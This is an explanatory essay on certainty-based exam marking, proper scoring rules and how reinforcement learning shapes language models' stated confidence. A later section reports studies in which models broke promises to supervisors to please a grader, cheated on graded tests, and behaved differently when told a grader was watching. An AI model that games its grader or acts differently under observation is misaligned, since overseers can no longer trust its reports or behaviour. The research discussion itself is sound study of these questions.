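# How trained language models differ from students when honest confidence is rewarded

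## What is certainty-based marking, and why is it applied to language models?

Certainty-based marking is a way of marking exams in which students state how sure they are of each answer. The mark depends on both whether the answer is correct and how sure the student claimed to be. Anthony Gardner-Medwin, a physiologist at University College London (UCL), introduced a simple three-level version in 1994 for medical students revising on computers. UCL later adopted it for parts of its medical exams, and the online teaching platform Moodle now includes it. Karlsson and Lunander (2025), in *A Continuous Scoring Function for Confidence-Based Marking using Multiple Choice Questions*, trace the general idea back almost a hundred years and list current uses in medicine, law, engineering and language teaching, though most multiple-choice tests still just count right answers.

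Researchers have recently begun to apply the same principle to language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. A model can output a number for its confidence along with its answer, and its training rewards can depend on both. The argument that such training should lead models to report their confidence honestly comes from exams, where it rests on simple arithmetic.

### The marks

*Confidence assessment in the teaching of basic science* (Gardner-Medwin, 1995) sets out the scheme. After choosing an answer, the student picks certainty level 1, 2 or 3. A right answer earns 1, 2 or 3 marks respectively, a wrong one earns 0, −2 or −6, and a blank earns 0. In the table, p is the probability that the answer is right, given the information the student has.

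| Certainty level | Mark if right | Mark if wrong | Expected mark | Best choice when p is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (low) | 1 | 0 | p | below 2/3 |
| 2 (middle) | 2 | −2 | 4p − 2 | between 2/3 and 4/5 |
| 3 (high) | 3 | −6 | 9p − 6 | above 4/5 |

The expected mark at each level is the sum of the possible marks, weighted by their probabilities. At level 3, the student gains 3 marks with probability p and loses 6 with probability 1 − p, so the expected mark is 3p − 6(1 − p) = 9p − 6. At level 2, it is 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2. At level 1, a wrong answer loses no marks, so the expected mark is p. A student who wants as many marks as possible picks the level with the highest expected mark. Levels 1 and 2 tie when p = 4p − 2, which gives p = 2/3, and levels 2 and 3 tie when 4p − 2 = 9p − 6, which gives p = 4/5.

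A student with a 70% chance of being right has an expected mark of 0.8 at level 2, 0.7 at level 1 and 0.3 at level 3. Overstating confidence therefore loses half a mark on average, and understating it loses a tenth. At 95%, level 3 is the best choice, with an expected mark of 2.55 compared with only 0.95 at level 1. On average, nobody gains by claiming more or less certainty than they have.

Changing the penalties can easily remove that property. Gardner-Medwin's *Confidence-Based Marking* (2006) describes a similar scheme, wrongly credited to UCL, with penalties of −1, −2 and −3. Its expected marks are 2p − 1, 4p − 2 and 6p − 3, which are all multiples of 2p − 1, so level 3 is best whenever p is above one half and a blank is best whenever p is below it. Students who choose level 1 or 2 in good faith can therefore expect fewer marks than they could have had. Other changes preserve the property.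 For questions with more than two options, where a student's favourite answer may well have a p below one half, UCL tried penalties of 0, −1 and −4. These move the switching points to 1/2 and 3/4, but students still maximise their expected marks by reporting their confidence honestly.

Examiners also get something out of the extra information. Gardner-Medwin (2006), in *Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking*, compared the two ways of scoring in 17 UCL medical exams, each with 250–300 true/false questions and more than 300 students. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently the questions of an exam rank the students, was 92.4% for certainty-based scores and 88.7% for the number of right answers. Certainty-based scores on half of the questions even predicted the number right on the other half slightly better than the number right did. (The analysis first raised the scores of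 students who had misjudged their certainty, which may flatter the scheme a little.)

### Proper scoring rules

Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines the term for forecasts in general. A rule is proper if forecasters maximise their expected score by issuing the forecast they believe, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a lower expected score. Gardner-Medwin's marks are proper but coarse, since a tick at level 3 shows only that p is above 4/5. Getting someone to report a specific number from 0 to 1 requires a rule that works on a continuous scale.

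The most common choice is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. The candidate reports a confidence q, and the result is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score is the squared difference between q and the result. A lower score is better, so the reward is the negative of the score.

The expected gap takes one line of algebra. With probability p the answer is right and the squared gap is (1 − q)²; with probability 1 − p it is wrong and the squared gap is q². Then

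p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term p(1 − p) comes from the candidate's uncertainty and does not depend on q, so no choice of report can lower it. The candidate controls only (q − p)², which is zero for an honest report, q = p, and positive for any other. A misreport raises the expected penalty by exactly this amount, whether it is too high or too low and whatever the value of p. Someone with a 70% chance of being right who reports 0.9 adds 0.04 to their average penalty. Reporting 0.8 adds only 0.01, because halving the exaggeration quarters the added penalty. The Brier score therefore gives very little incentive to correct a small misreport.

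Squaring matters because the plain distance between report and result doesn't reward honest confidence. The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) include both this distance and the Brier score among their example losses. The expected value of the plain distance is p + (1 − 2p)q, a straight line in q, so its minimum is at one end. Anyone with p above one half does best to report 1, which is the same fault the lookalike exam had.

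Many other proper rules exist. Karlsson and Lunander wanted a right answer to earn exactly the reported confidence q, and worked out what mark a wrong answer must get for honesty to be best. The expected score has zero slope at q = p only if the mark for a wrong answer falls at the rate q/(1 − q) as q rises, so that mark must be q + ln(1 − q) plus a constant. The penalty is infinite at q = 1, which no exam board would accept, so Karlsson and Lunander replaced it with −5. Gardner-Medwin's marks have a similar shape. On true/false questions, they roughly follow the logarithm of the probability that the student gave to the correct option.

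### Calibration and discrimination

A proper scoring rule rewards both calibration and discrimination. Confidence is calibrated when it matches the share of answers that are correct, so about 70% of answers given with 0.7 confidence should be right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level.

Suppose three students answer the same ten questions and each gets six right. Ann reports a confidence of 0.6 on every answer. Ben reports 0.8 on five answers, four of them right, and 0.4 on the other five, two of them right. Cleo reports 0.9 on her six right answers and 0.8 on her four wrong ones.

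| Student | Expected calibration error | Discrimination | Average Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| Cleo | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.26 |

Expected calibration error is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. The discrimination column shows AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked right answer has a higher reported confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means no discrimination, and 1 means every right answer has a higher reported confidence than every wrong one.

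Ann is perfectly calibrated, but her reports don't help anyone decide which answers to check. Cleo's numbers are badly inflated (none of the answers she put at 0.8 was right), yet a teacher who knew her habits could use them to pick out every error. Relabelling Cleo's numbers would correct them, but no relabelling would make Ann's reports show which answers are wrong. Ben, who is partly calibrated and can partly tell his right answers from his wrong ones, gets the best Brier score, and he would also beat Ann by 8 to 6 under Gardner-Medwin's marks.

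Students can choose the right confidence level reasonably well. In Gardner-Medwin's first data, from 107 revision sessions on true/false physiology questions, 56% of answers at level 1 were right, 71% at level 2 and 83% at level 3. Each figure falls within the range where that level is the best choice. The students were volunteers practising for an exam, and the figures are averages across all of them.

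### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards a guess

Most exams give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, however certain the student is. A guess with probability p of being right is therefore worth p points on average, while a blank is worth 0. When students don't know an answer, they guess on multiple-choice exams and bluff on written ones. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the same incentive keeps language models producing confident falsehoods, or "hallucinations". Most of the tests developers use to compare models are scored this way. Of ten influential tests examined in the paper, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only a little. On such a test, a model that signals its uncertainty and never makes anything up would score lower than an otherwise identical model that always guesses when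 unsure.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) brought the argument to *Nature* the following year. It compared two older OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini got 20.6% right and GPT-5-mini 16.0%, so o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy. But o4-mini was also wrong on 76.8% of the questions, against 20.8% for GPT-5-mini, which gave no answer to most of the rest. If a correct answer earns one point and an error loses one, GPT-5-mini ranks higher, with about −5 points per hundred questions against −56 for o4-mini.

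Kalai and colleagues propose a remedy that also comes from exams, which is to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself. Several national tests, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have deducted marks for errors and told candidates so in advance. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and a blank scores 0, then an answer with probability p of being correct is worth p − L(1 − p) on average. Answering is better than leaving a blank only when p is above L/(1 + L). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

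Stating the scoring rule in the prompt changes what models output. When GPT-5-mini was told that only correct answers earned credit, it left 1.5% of questions unanswered, down from 63.2%, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%. In a separate test, four leading models of late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) abstained more often when the stated penalty was higher, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, worse than if they had declined every question.

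The comparison with students holds for the scoring rule but is weaker for how students and models come to guess. A student bluffs on purpose to get marks. In Kalai and colleagues' account, a model need not decide to bluff, because developers choose data, designs and training methods by their test scores, so choices that favour guessing are kept. Training can also encourage guessing more directly. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) points out that a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise is an accuracy target, not a proper scoring rule, so it should be expected to produce an overconfident model. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) likewise names the incentive to guess when uncertain as a key limitation of such training.

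### Two uses for a model's report

When errors are penalized, a model only has to choose whether to answer or abstain, whereas certainty-based marking has it report how confident it is. Developers can use that report in two places.

One use of certainty-based marking is in training language models. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many outputs, a program scores each one, and an update makes outputs like the higher-scoring ones more likely. A confidence-based reward scores an answer on both its correctness and the confidence stated with it. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) gave one point for a correct answer and subtracted the Brier score of the stated confidence. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and they removed some of those paragraphs. The version trained on correctness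 alone had an expected calibration error of 0.37 and discrimination of 0.50, which is chance level. The version trained with the Brier term had a calibration error of 0.03 and discrimination of 0.69, with almost the same accuracy (62.1%, compared with 63.0% for correctness alone).

Other papers derive similar rewards in different ways. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies a Brier-type score directly to the probabilities that a model assigns to the possible confidence values. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from an exam with a penalty threshold and averages its reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1. The result again combines correctness with a Brier score.

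The other use comes after training, when nobody yet knows which answers are right. A hospital or a law firm cannot have an expert check everything a model produces, so it might set a review threshold, τ, and send a human expert only the outputs with a stated confidence below τ. If reports are honest and τ is 0.8, the expert sees every output with more than one chance in five of being wrong. If the three students' answers were model outputs and τ were 0.5, the expert would receive five of Ben's answers, including three of his four errors, but none of Ann's or Cleo's, so all their errors would go unreviewed. At τ = 0.85, the expert would receive only Cleo's four errors from her answers, but only someone who already knew how inflated her stated confidence was would think to choose that threshold.

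Acting on the reported confidence matters because a well-calibrated model can still give bad answers. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that is always wrong and always reports 0 confidence has no calibration error. They add that withholding such answers may be better than showing them to users, some of whom disregard low-confidence warnings.

Exams offer little precedent for this use. *Certainty-based marking at UCL and Imperial College* (Gardner-Medwin and Curtin, 2006) briefly describes the nearest one, a clinical course at Imperial College London in which certainty levels stood for clinical judgements, such as being willing to proceed on the basis of an answer or needing to confirm it first. But these were self-assessed answers in a seminar, and choosing "need to confirm" did not bring in a consultant to check them.

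### What makes honesty pay in an exam

The arithmetic shows that an honest report of confidence has the highest expected mark. Concluding that students will report honestly requires five further assumptions, and later sections test each one on language models.

1. The candidate understands the rule. Gardner-Medwin kept the marks simple enough to remember, and UCL's students had extensive online practice before they met the scheme in an exam.

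2. The candidate chooses the report. A student ticks a level and could have ticked another. In UCL's early software, a student with second thoughts at that stage could even go back and change the answer.

3. The candidate cares about expected marks. Someone who dreads a −6 out of proportion, or who needs a lucky streak to pass, has reason to tick a different level.

4. The candidate can sense their own certainty. Karlsson and Lunander distinguish the probability that a student perceives from the share of such answers that prove right. Marks give the student a reason to report what they perceive, but they cannot make the perception accurate.

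5. The candidate gains or loses nothing else by the report. Even in exams this is not quite true at first: Gardner-Medwin noticed newcomers, staff especially, who took anything below level 3 as a blow to their ego, until a few negative marks changed their minds. Under the Brier score, any outside gain larger than (q − p)² is enough to make a misreport pay.

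## How does a reward change a model's stated confidence if the model does not choose it?

A student can choose between confidence levels 2 and 3 based on how each is marked. A language model states its confidence the same way it writes everything else. It assigns a probability to each possible next word, and a program uses those probabilities to draw one at random. In ordinary training, the reward is not part of the model's input. A training program uses it to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine the probabilities, and this makes some confidence reports more common. Honest reports can emerge from this process, but they depend on the combined effect of rewards over thousands of samples, which can go wrong in ways that would not affect a student who knows the marking rule.

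### One training step

In each step of a policy gradient method, the model samples several outputs for a question, each with an answer and a stated confidence. A program scores each output and subtracts the group's average score. Researchers call the difference the advantage. The program then changes the model's weights to make outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative one less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

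Suppose a model answers a certain kind of question correctly 70% of the time and has no information that distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. The honest report is then 0.7. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the model can report only 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, and that the reward is the negative of the Brier score.

| Report | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
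|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.7 | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 |
| 0.9 | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.25 |

A stated confidence of 0.7 earns the most on average, but it is never the best of the three on any single question, because 0.9 earns more when the answer is right and 0.5 earns more when it is wrong. The advantage of 0.7 appears only when the program adds up the rewards from many questions.

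The model has a raw score for each report, called a logit, and turns the three logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Averaged over right and wrong answers, one step pushes the logit of a report in proportion to

(probability of the report) × (its average reward − the average reward over all reports).

If the three reports are equally likely, the overall average is −0.2367. The report 0.7 beats that average by 0.0267, so the push on its logit is a third of that, or about 0.0089, and the other two logits each fall by half as much. Suppose instead that an overconfident model says 0.9 nine times in ten and each of the others 5% of the time. The overall average drops to −0.248, so 0.7 now beats it by 0.038. But the model says 0.7 only once in twenty samples, so the push is 0.05 × 0.038, or about 0.0019, which is about a fifth of the earlier push even though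 this model needs more correction.

These small differences compound. The next table follows the same three-report model with a step size of 1 and no sampling noise. The reports 0.5 and 0.7 start with equal probability, and 0.9 has the rest.

| Starting probability of 0.7 | First push on its logit | Steps until the model says 0.7 half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 0.0089 | 48 |
| 1 in 20 | 0.0019 | about 340 |
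| 1 in 1,000 | 0.00004 | about 12,700 |

### Reports that rarely or never come up

A student who hears the rule can switch to the honest level at once, even without having ticked it before. Students learn partly from their marks, but a student who has just lost six marks can also work out what level 1 would have earned. A policy gradient compares only the reports the model actually made, so if the model never reports 0.7, no training step can single out that value. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) illustrates the limiting case with a simulated model that has a finite table of possible actions. A trait that correlates with reward spreads through the model's behaviour, but a trait that no action displays can neither grow nor shrink.

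*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) shows how often a good action must come up for small language models playing text puzzles. In one puzzle, a key opens a locked chest four times in five, but in a few games the lock has changed, so the key never works and a hammer does. After the key fails twice, the hammer is the better choice for a typical chest. The researchers wrote all nine million practice games themselves, so they controlled how often switching to the hammer appeared in a model's training before reinforcement learning began.

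When the switch appeared in 1 of 23 decisions after two failures, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned it. When it appeared in 1 of 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs did. Training even cut the hammer's already small probability by a quarter to a half, because the key usually worked and kept earning rewards. The best predictor of success was the number of groups in which at least one attempt would use the hammer and win. A run had a 10% chance of learning the switch with 10 such groups, 50% with about 35 and 90% with 80. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that had seemed unlearnable.

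Stated confidence is probably easier to shift than a choice between two tools. The hammer either opens the chest or fails, whereas the Brier score gives partial credit. If an answer has a 0.7 chance of being right, reporting 0.8 earns more reward on average than reporting 0.9, so an overconfident model can gradually become more honest as training reinforces the lower reports it already makes occasionally. Habits can also carry over to new cases. In one run, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues never saw the model try the hammer on a particular obstacle, yet its probability of switching to the hammer on that obstacle rose by 93 percentage points, because it had learned a general habit of trying the other tool. A model could likewise start to say 0.7 on questions where it had never said so, provided it had been rewarded for saying so on others.

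### How the update rule can undo the scoring rule

A proper scoring rule settles what each report earns. The training program still has to turn those earnings into changes of the weights, and a common way of doing so destroys the property that makes the rule proper. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a method that many developers use for training models to reason, divides each advantage by the spread of the rewards in its group:

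advantage = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose that the model in the example no longer reports 0.5, and that every report in a group concerns the same answer. A report of 0.9 earns 0.08 more than 0.7 when the answer is right and 0.32 less when it is wrong. Over ten typical questions, 0.9 gains 7 × 0.08 = 0.56 and loses 3 × 0.32 = 0.96, so the honest report, 0.7, earns more overall. Dividing by the spread makes all of these differences the same size, so 0.9 is now favored because it does better on seven of the ten questions. This removes the extra penalty that the Brier score is meant to impose on confident errors.

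Bereket and Leskovec (2025) discovered the problem in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* and tested it in two settings. They rewarded predictions with the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, which is also a proper scoring rule. The first test used 10,000 simulated yes/no questions in 20 categories, each with its own true rate of "yes", and a minimal model that could state any probability from 0.01 to 0.99. After training with GRPO, the model stated 0.99 for every category with a true rate above one half and 0.01 for every category below it. In the second test, Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, predicted whether disabling a particular gene would strongly affect a particular trait of a cell, and its predictions were scored against real laboratory results. The table gives the expected calibration error, including results for RLOO and PPO, two other policy gradient methods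 that do not divide by the group's spread.

| Method | Simulated questions | Gene experiments |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 |

A developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed these changes, because accuracy was 75% for every method on the simulated questions and 67–68% on the genes. But discrimination fell from 0.82 to 0.75 in the simulation, since a model left with only two confidence levels to report cannot rank its predictions finely.

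A year later Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, worked out which report the normalised update favours. Write σ₁ for the spread of rewards across the model's reports when the answer is right, and σ₀ for the spread when it is wrong. In large groups, the update behaves as if the true chance of being correct were

(p/σ₁) / (p/σ₁ + (1 − p)/σ₀).

The honest report remains the target only if the two spreads are equal. For a model whose reports vary slightly around some value q, a little algebra turns this into a rule about odds: the target's odds are the honest odds multiplied by the odds of the current report. A model that already reports 0.7 therefore has a target with odds of 7/3 × 7/3, or about 0.84. Once it reports 0.84 the target is about 0.93, and so on towards certainty. (For a narrow spread the rule is the same with the Brier score and the logarithmic one.)

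The distortion does not always produce overconfidence. By the same formula, a model that starts far too low, at 0.3, has a first target of 0.5, which is still too low. With more than two possible outcomes, Ye and colleagues show that the division can sharpen the probabilities, flatten them or move them from one outcome to another, depending on the spreads. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a much larger model than Bereket and Leskovec's, to forecast real events. The division also made its probabilities worse, while the accuracy of its top choice stayed largely unchanged.

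The bias depends on every report in a group facing the same outcome. When a model states confidence in its own answers, one group may contain both right and wrong answers. If such a group is large, the spread of rewards barely varies from one sample to the next, so dividing by it changes little besides the step size for that question. But many models give the same answer to a question nearly every time, so the whole group is right or wrong together and the bias returns.

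*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) analysed the division under rewards of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. There it multiplies all of a question's updates by a single factor, so the model takes longer steps on questions where longer steps are safe. This improved training for models of 1.5 billion parameters and made no clear difference at 7 billion. But the division can wreck a confidence-based reward, and removing it seems to do little harm under a right-or-wrong one.

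An exam board could make the same mistake by rescaling each question's marks by how much they vary across the class. Students would keep reporting their confidence honestly until they heard about the change, because they act on the announced rule. A model in training has not been told a rule, and its reports follow whatever the updates reinforce.

### When one reward covers the answer and the confidence

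A model's stated confidence can also change when the reward does not depend on it. Suppose a model answers a question many times. Half of its outputs state 0.9 and are right 80% of the time, while the other half state 0.6 and are right 50% of the time. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Outputs that state 0.9 earn more than average, so they become more common, and the model's average confidence rises from 0.75 towards 0.9. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* calls this hitchhiking and tracks such changes with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that relates the change in a trait's average to how closely the trait varies with reproductive success or, here, with reward.

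In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) use the same relationship to argue that the goals of accuracy and calibration conflict. They assume that confidence tends to be higher on right outputs than on wrong ones. Under this assumption, any step that raises accuracy also raises average confidence. If the model is already overconfident, better calibration requires lower confidence, so the gradients for accuracy and calibration point in partly opposite directions.

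The gradient conflict does not by itself make overconfidence worse on the training questions, because accuracy rises along with confidence. In the example above, accuracy rises from 65% towards 80% while confidence rises from 0.75 towards 0.9, so the gap stays at 0.1. The derivation does not show this because it treats accuracy as fixed when calculating the direction of the calibration gradient.

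Overconfidence did get worse on new questions. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems, rewarding only correctness, and tested it on AIME24, a set of hard competition problems. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and a measure of calibration error that counts only overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. They argue that a right-or-wrong reward is highest when the model gives one correct output with certainty, and that this certainty spills over to similar questions where the output is wrong. The puzzle models show the same loss of hedging on a small scale. Before reinforcement learning, they chose the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% of the time after two. These rates almost exactly matched the probability that the lock had changed. Afterwards, the rates were 10% and 77%. The models made better choices, but the rates no longer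 matched the probabilities, because the reward depended only on getting out of the room.

When a Brier term is added to the reward, the signal about confidence is weak beside the signal about the answer. The combined reward of Damani and colleagues gives one point for a right answer and subtracts the Brier score, so a wrong answer with an honest 0.1 scores −0.01 and a right answer with 0.9 scores 0.99. The wrong output is far below average, so the update discourages all of it, including the sensible "0.1" at the end. A wrong answer with 0.9 scores −0.81 and is discouraged more strongly, so over enough samples training still favors honest confidence. But with only a handful of outputs per question, the confidence signal can easily be lost. A student who gets one mark for both decisions can tell whether the answer or the tick was at fault.

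To remedy this, Ma and colleagues give one reward to the words of the reasoning and another to the words that state the confidence. The confidence reward compares the stated confidence both with whether that answer was right and with the share of right answers in the whole group, which is a steadier estimate of p than a single result. A student has no equivalent, because they can't answer the same question eight times independently. Across five mathematics benchmarks, the method cut Qwen3-8B's expected calibration error from 0.435 to 0.128, matched the accuracy of plain GRPO, and beat the combined reward's accuracy by 4.3%. Damani and colleagues lost almost no accuracy with the combined reward on their own questions, so the size of the trade-off seems to vary considerably with the task.

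### Do trained models pursue reward?

Everything so far treats the model as something that training shapes. Some researchers think that with enough training, a model will work out what scores well and do it, which would make it much more like a student taking an exam.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, made the best-known argument against assuming that a model trained with a reward will seek that reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) defines a reward optimiser as an agent that would reliably choose getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward. Turner then imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led to the good behaviour, such as recognising rubbish and steering towards the bin. The robot may later learn that the button causes these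 changes, but it has no evident reason to grab the button, because training has never strengthened decisions made for the button's sake. By this account, a model trained on the Brier score would acquire a habit of saying 0.7 on certain questions without coming to care about its score.

Training selects for models that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that these models need not want reward, since evolution selected for reproductive success and did not produce creatures that mainly pursue it. Selecting for reward also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in every training maze is the only red object, reward cannot separate agents that want the reward from those that want the goal or red things.

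Turner limits the claim to methods like the policy gradients described above, but it is incomplete even for those, because a simple training method can produce a network that does something more sophisticated than the method itself. Researchers have used plain policy gradients to train networks to pull one of two levers, with past rewards among the inputs. If the levers' rewards are then swapped, such a network changes levers after a few failures, even with its weights frozen, because it has learned to track which lever is rewarded. Language models have also been trained on plenty of text about graders and rewards before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about reward that it can strengthen. Turner did not analyse the effect of this earlier training, and conceded that a broad range of tasks might reinforce reward-directed thinking, since it is the one thing useful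 on all of them.

Researchers have since followed up on that concession. *Physics of RL*, a post presenting a toy mathematical model, finds that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to take over, even if it starts out very rare. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo and three other organisations, offers a general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. Finding out how the grader scores and acting on it helps in every environment, so variety should favour that policy over a habit of saying 0.7 that helps on only one kind of question.

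The most direct evidence comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. A model that acts to please its grader looks identical to one that acts as its developers intend when the grader and developers favour the same behaviour, so the researchers made the two conflict. They further trained two copies of one model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that values honesty, and the other reversed the roles. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

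The models were snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one long run of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. With a late snapshot, the copy that believed the grader rewarded task completion broke its promise 87% of the time, and the copy that believed it rewarded honesty did so 9% of the time. With an early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader generally grew over the run, while preferences between two other authorities changed little.

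Both copies had the same history of rewards, so that history alone cannot explain why they behaved differently. The difference came from what they believed about the grader, which is hard to reconcile with the view that reward only carves grooves into a model. Their behaviour still doesn't meet Turner's definition of a reward optimiser, because a model can respond to what it believes about a grader without preferring reward to everything else. A comment under Turner's later post, *2025-era "reward hacking" does not show that reward is the optimization target*, similarly argues that the evidence counts against pure reward optimisers but suggests that training may turn capable models into partial "fitness-seekers".

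It is unclear how general the effect is. vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). But Højmark and colleagues found that training gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. This suggests that the kind of training probably matters as much as the amount.

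The behaviour may also appear only in situations that look like tests. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment by Qi and colleagues at Anthropic, who trained a version of Claude on the worst-designed tasks they could find. That version cheated freely on graded tasks but behaved no worse than the ordinary version elsewhere, until the researchers told it that a grader was watching. If stated confidence follows the same pattern, a model could report its confidence differently to a user than it does under a confidence-based reward.

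### When "the model chooses its report" is a fair description

A student chooses a report in the sense that they would report a different confidence if they were given a different rule and understood it. The same standard can apply to a model. Suppose the prompt announces the Brier score, and the model reports 0.7 on answers of which 70% are right. The prompt then announces a penalty equal to the absolute difference between the report and the result, which makes 1 the best report for those answers. If the model moves to 1 on the same answers without further training, it is using the rule, whereas if it still reports 0.7, it has a habit, though a good one.

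Some models pass a crude version of this test. Kalai and colleagues found that the models they tested guessed or abstained according to the scoring rule in the prompt, though they were poor at finding the best response to it. This behavior could be partly habit, since exams and advice about guessing are common in the text that models learn from. A stronger test would use an unfamiliar rule under which the best report is surprising.

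Another weakness of prompts is that a capable model may recognise the announcement as a test and respond to that. This is partly why Højmark and colleagues used documents to instil beliefs. Their experiments concerned coding style and honesty, but the design would suit stated confidence well. One copy of a model would learn from documents that graders use the Brier score, and the other that graders favour high confidence whether or not the answer is right. If the copies were equally accurate but stated different confidence, their beliefs about the grader would be affecting the confidence they state.

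Astral Codex Ten also describes a distinction that the pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist draws between a model's reflexes and its goal-seeking. A reflex takes no reasoning and persists however often the model is told to stop, as when a model keeps using clickbait phrasing after a hundred complaints. Goal-seeking behaviour develops over long stretches of reasoning and depends on what it will achieve. Nostalgebraist suspects that everyday overconfidence is a reflex. A confidence figure that a model states immediately after its answer fits the description of a reflex better than one it reaches after writing out how the figure will be scored.

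Choosing to misstate confidence also requires a private estimate that differs from the stated one. A student who is 70% certain but ticks level 3 has such an estimate. We would have to measure whether a model has an estimate of p apart from the number it states. If it has none, an inflated report is an error rather than a choice.

If a model's stated confidence is a habit learned in training, it stays the same when the payoffs change after deployment. Developers can change it only by training the model again, which is slow if the model rarely gives the honest report. A model that chooses its reports can change them within a single conversation, for example after learning that any answer with a stated confidence below 0.8 goes to an expert for checking.

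## Do risk attitudes distort a model's report as they distort a student's?

A proper scoring rule gives an honest report the highest score on average. That is a good reason to be honest for a student who values every mark equally, whether gained or lost. Many students don't, and some of them may do better by their own standards if they report dishonestly. A language model has no degree at stake, but its developers can train it on an objective that weighs good and bad results unequally, and it also learns to write from people who weigh them unequally.

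### When a lost mark counts double

Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. It is central to prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 account of how people choose under risk. Suppose a student sitting an exam with certainty-based marking feels every lost mark as if it were two. The penalties of 0, −2 and −6 then feel like 0, −4 and −12, so the two levels with penalties are worth less to the student.

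| | Lost marks count once | Lost marks count double |
|---|---|---|
| Value of level 1 | p | p |
| Value of level 2 | 4p − 2 | 6p − 4 |
| Value of level 3 | 9p − 6 | 15p − 12 |
| Switch from level 1 to 2 at | 67% | 80% |
| Switch from level 2 to 3 at | 80% | 89% |

Expressed as odds, the switching points were 2 to 1 and 4 to 1, and they are now 4 to 1 and 8 to 1. In general, counting lost marks λ times as much as gained ones multiplies the odds at each switching point by λ.

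A student who is 85% sure should tick level 3 and expect 1.65 marks. A loss-averse student ticks level 2 instead and expects 1.4, giving up a quarter of a mark on average to avoid the risk of a −6. An examiner could notice the habit, because answers at level 2 would be 80% to 89% likely to be right instead of 67% to 80%, and the share of right answers would also rise at the other two levels. But a student who underrates their own knowledge without being loss-averse would produce the same pattern.

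On a continuous scale the distortion depends on how the value of marks curves. Take the Brier score turned into a positive reward, so that a report q earns 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right and 1 − q² if it is wrong. Let u be the value the student puts on a reward, and u′ its slope, which is how much a little extra reward is worth at that point. Setting the slope of the expected value to zero gives the best report:

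q/(1 − q) = p/(1 − p) × u′(reward if right) / u′(reward if wrong).

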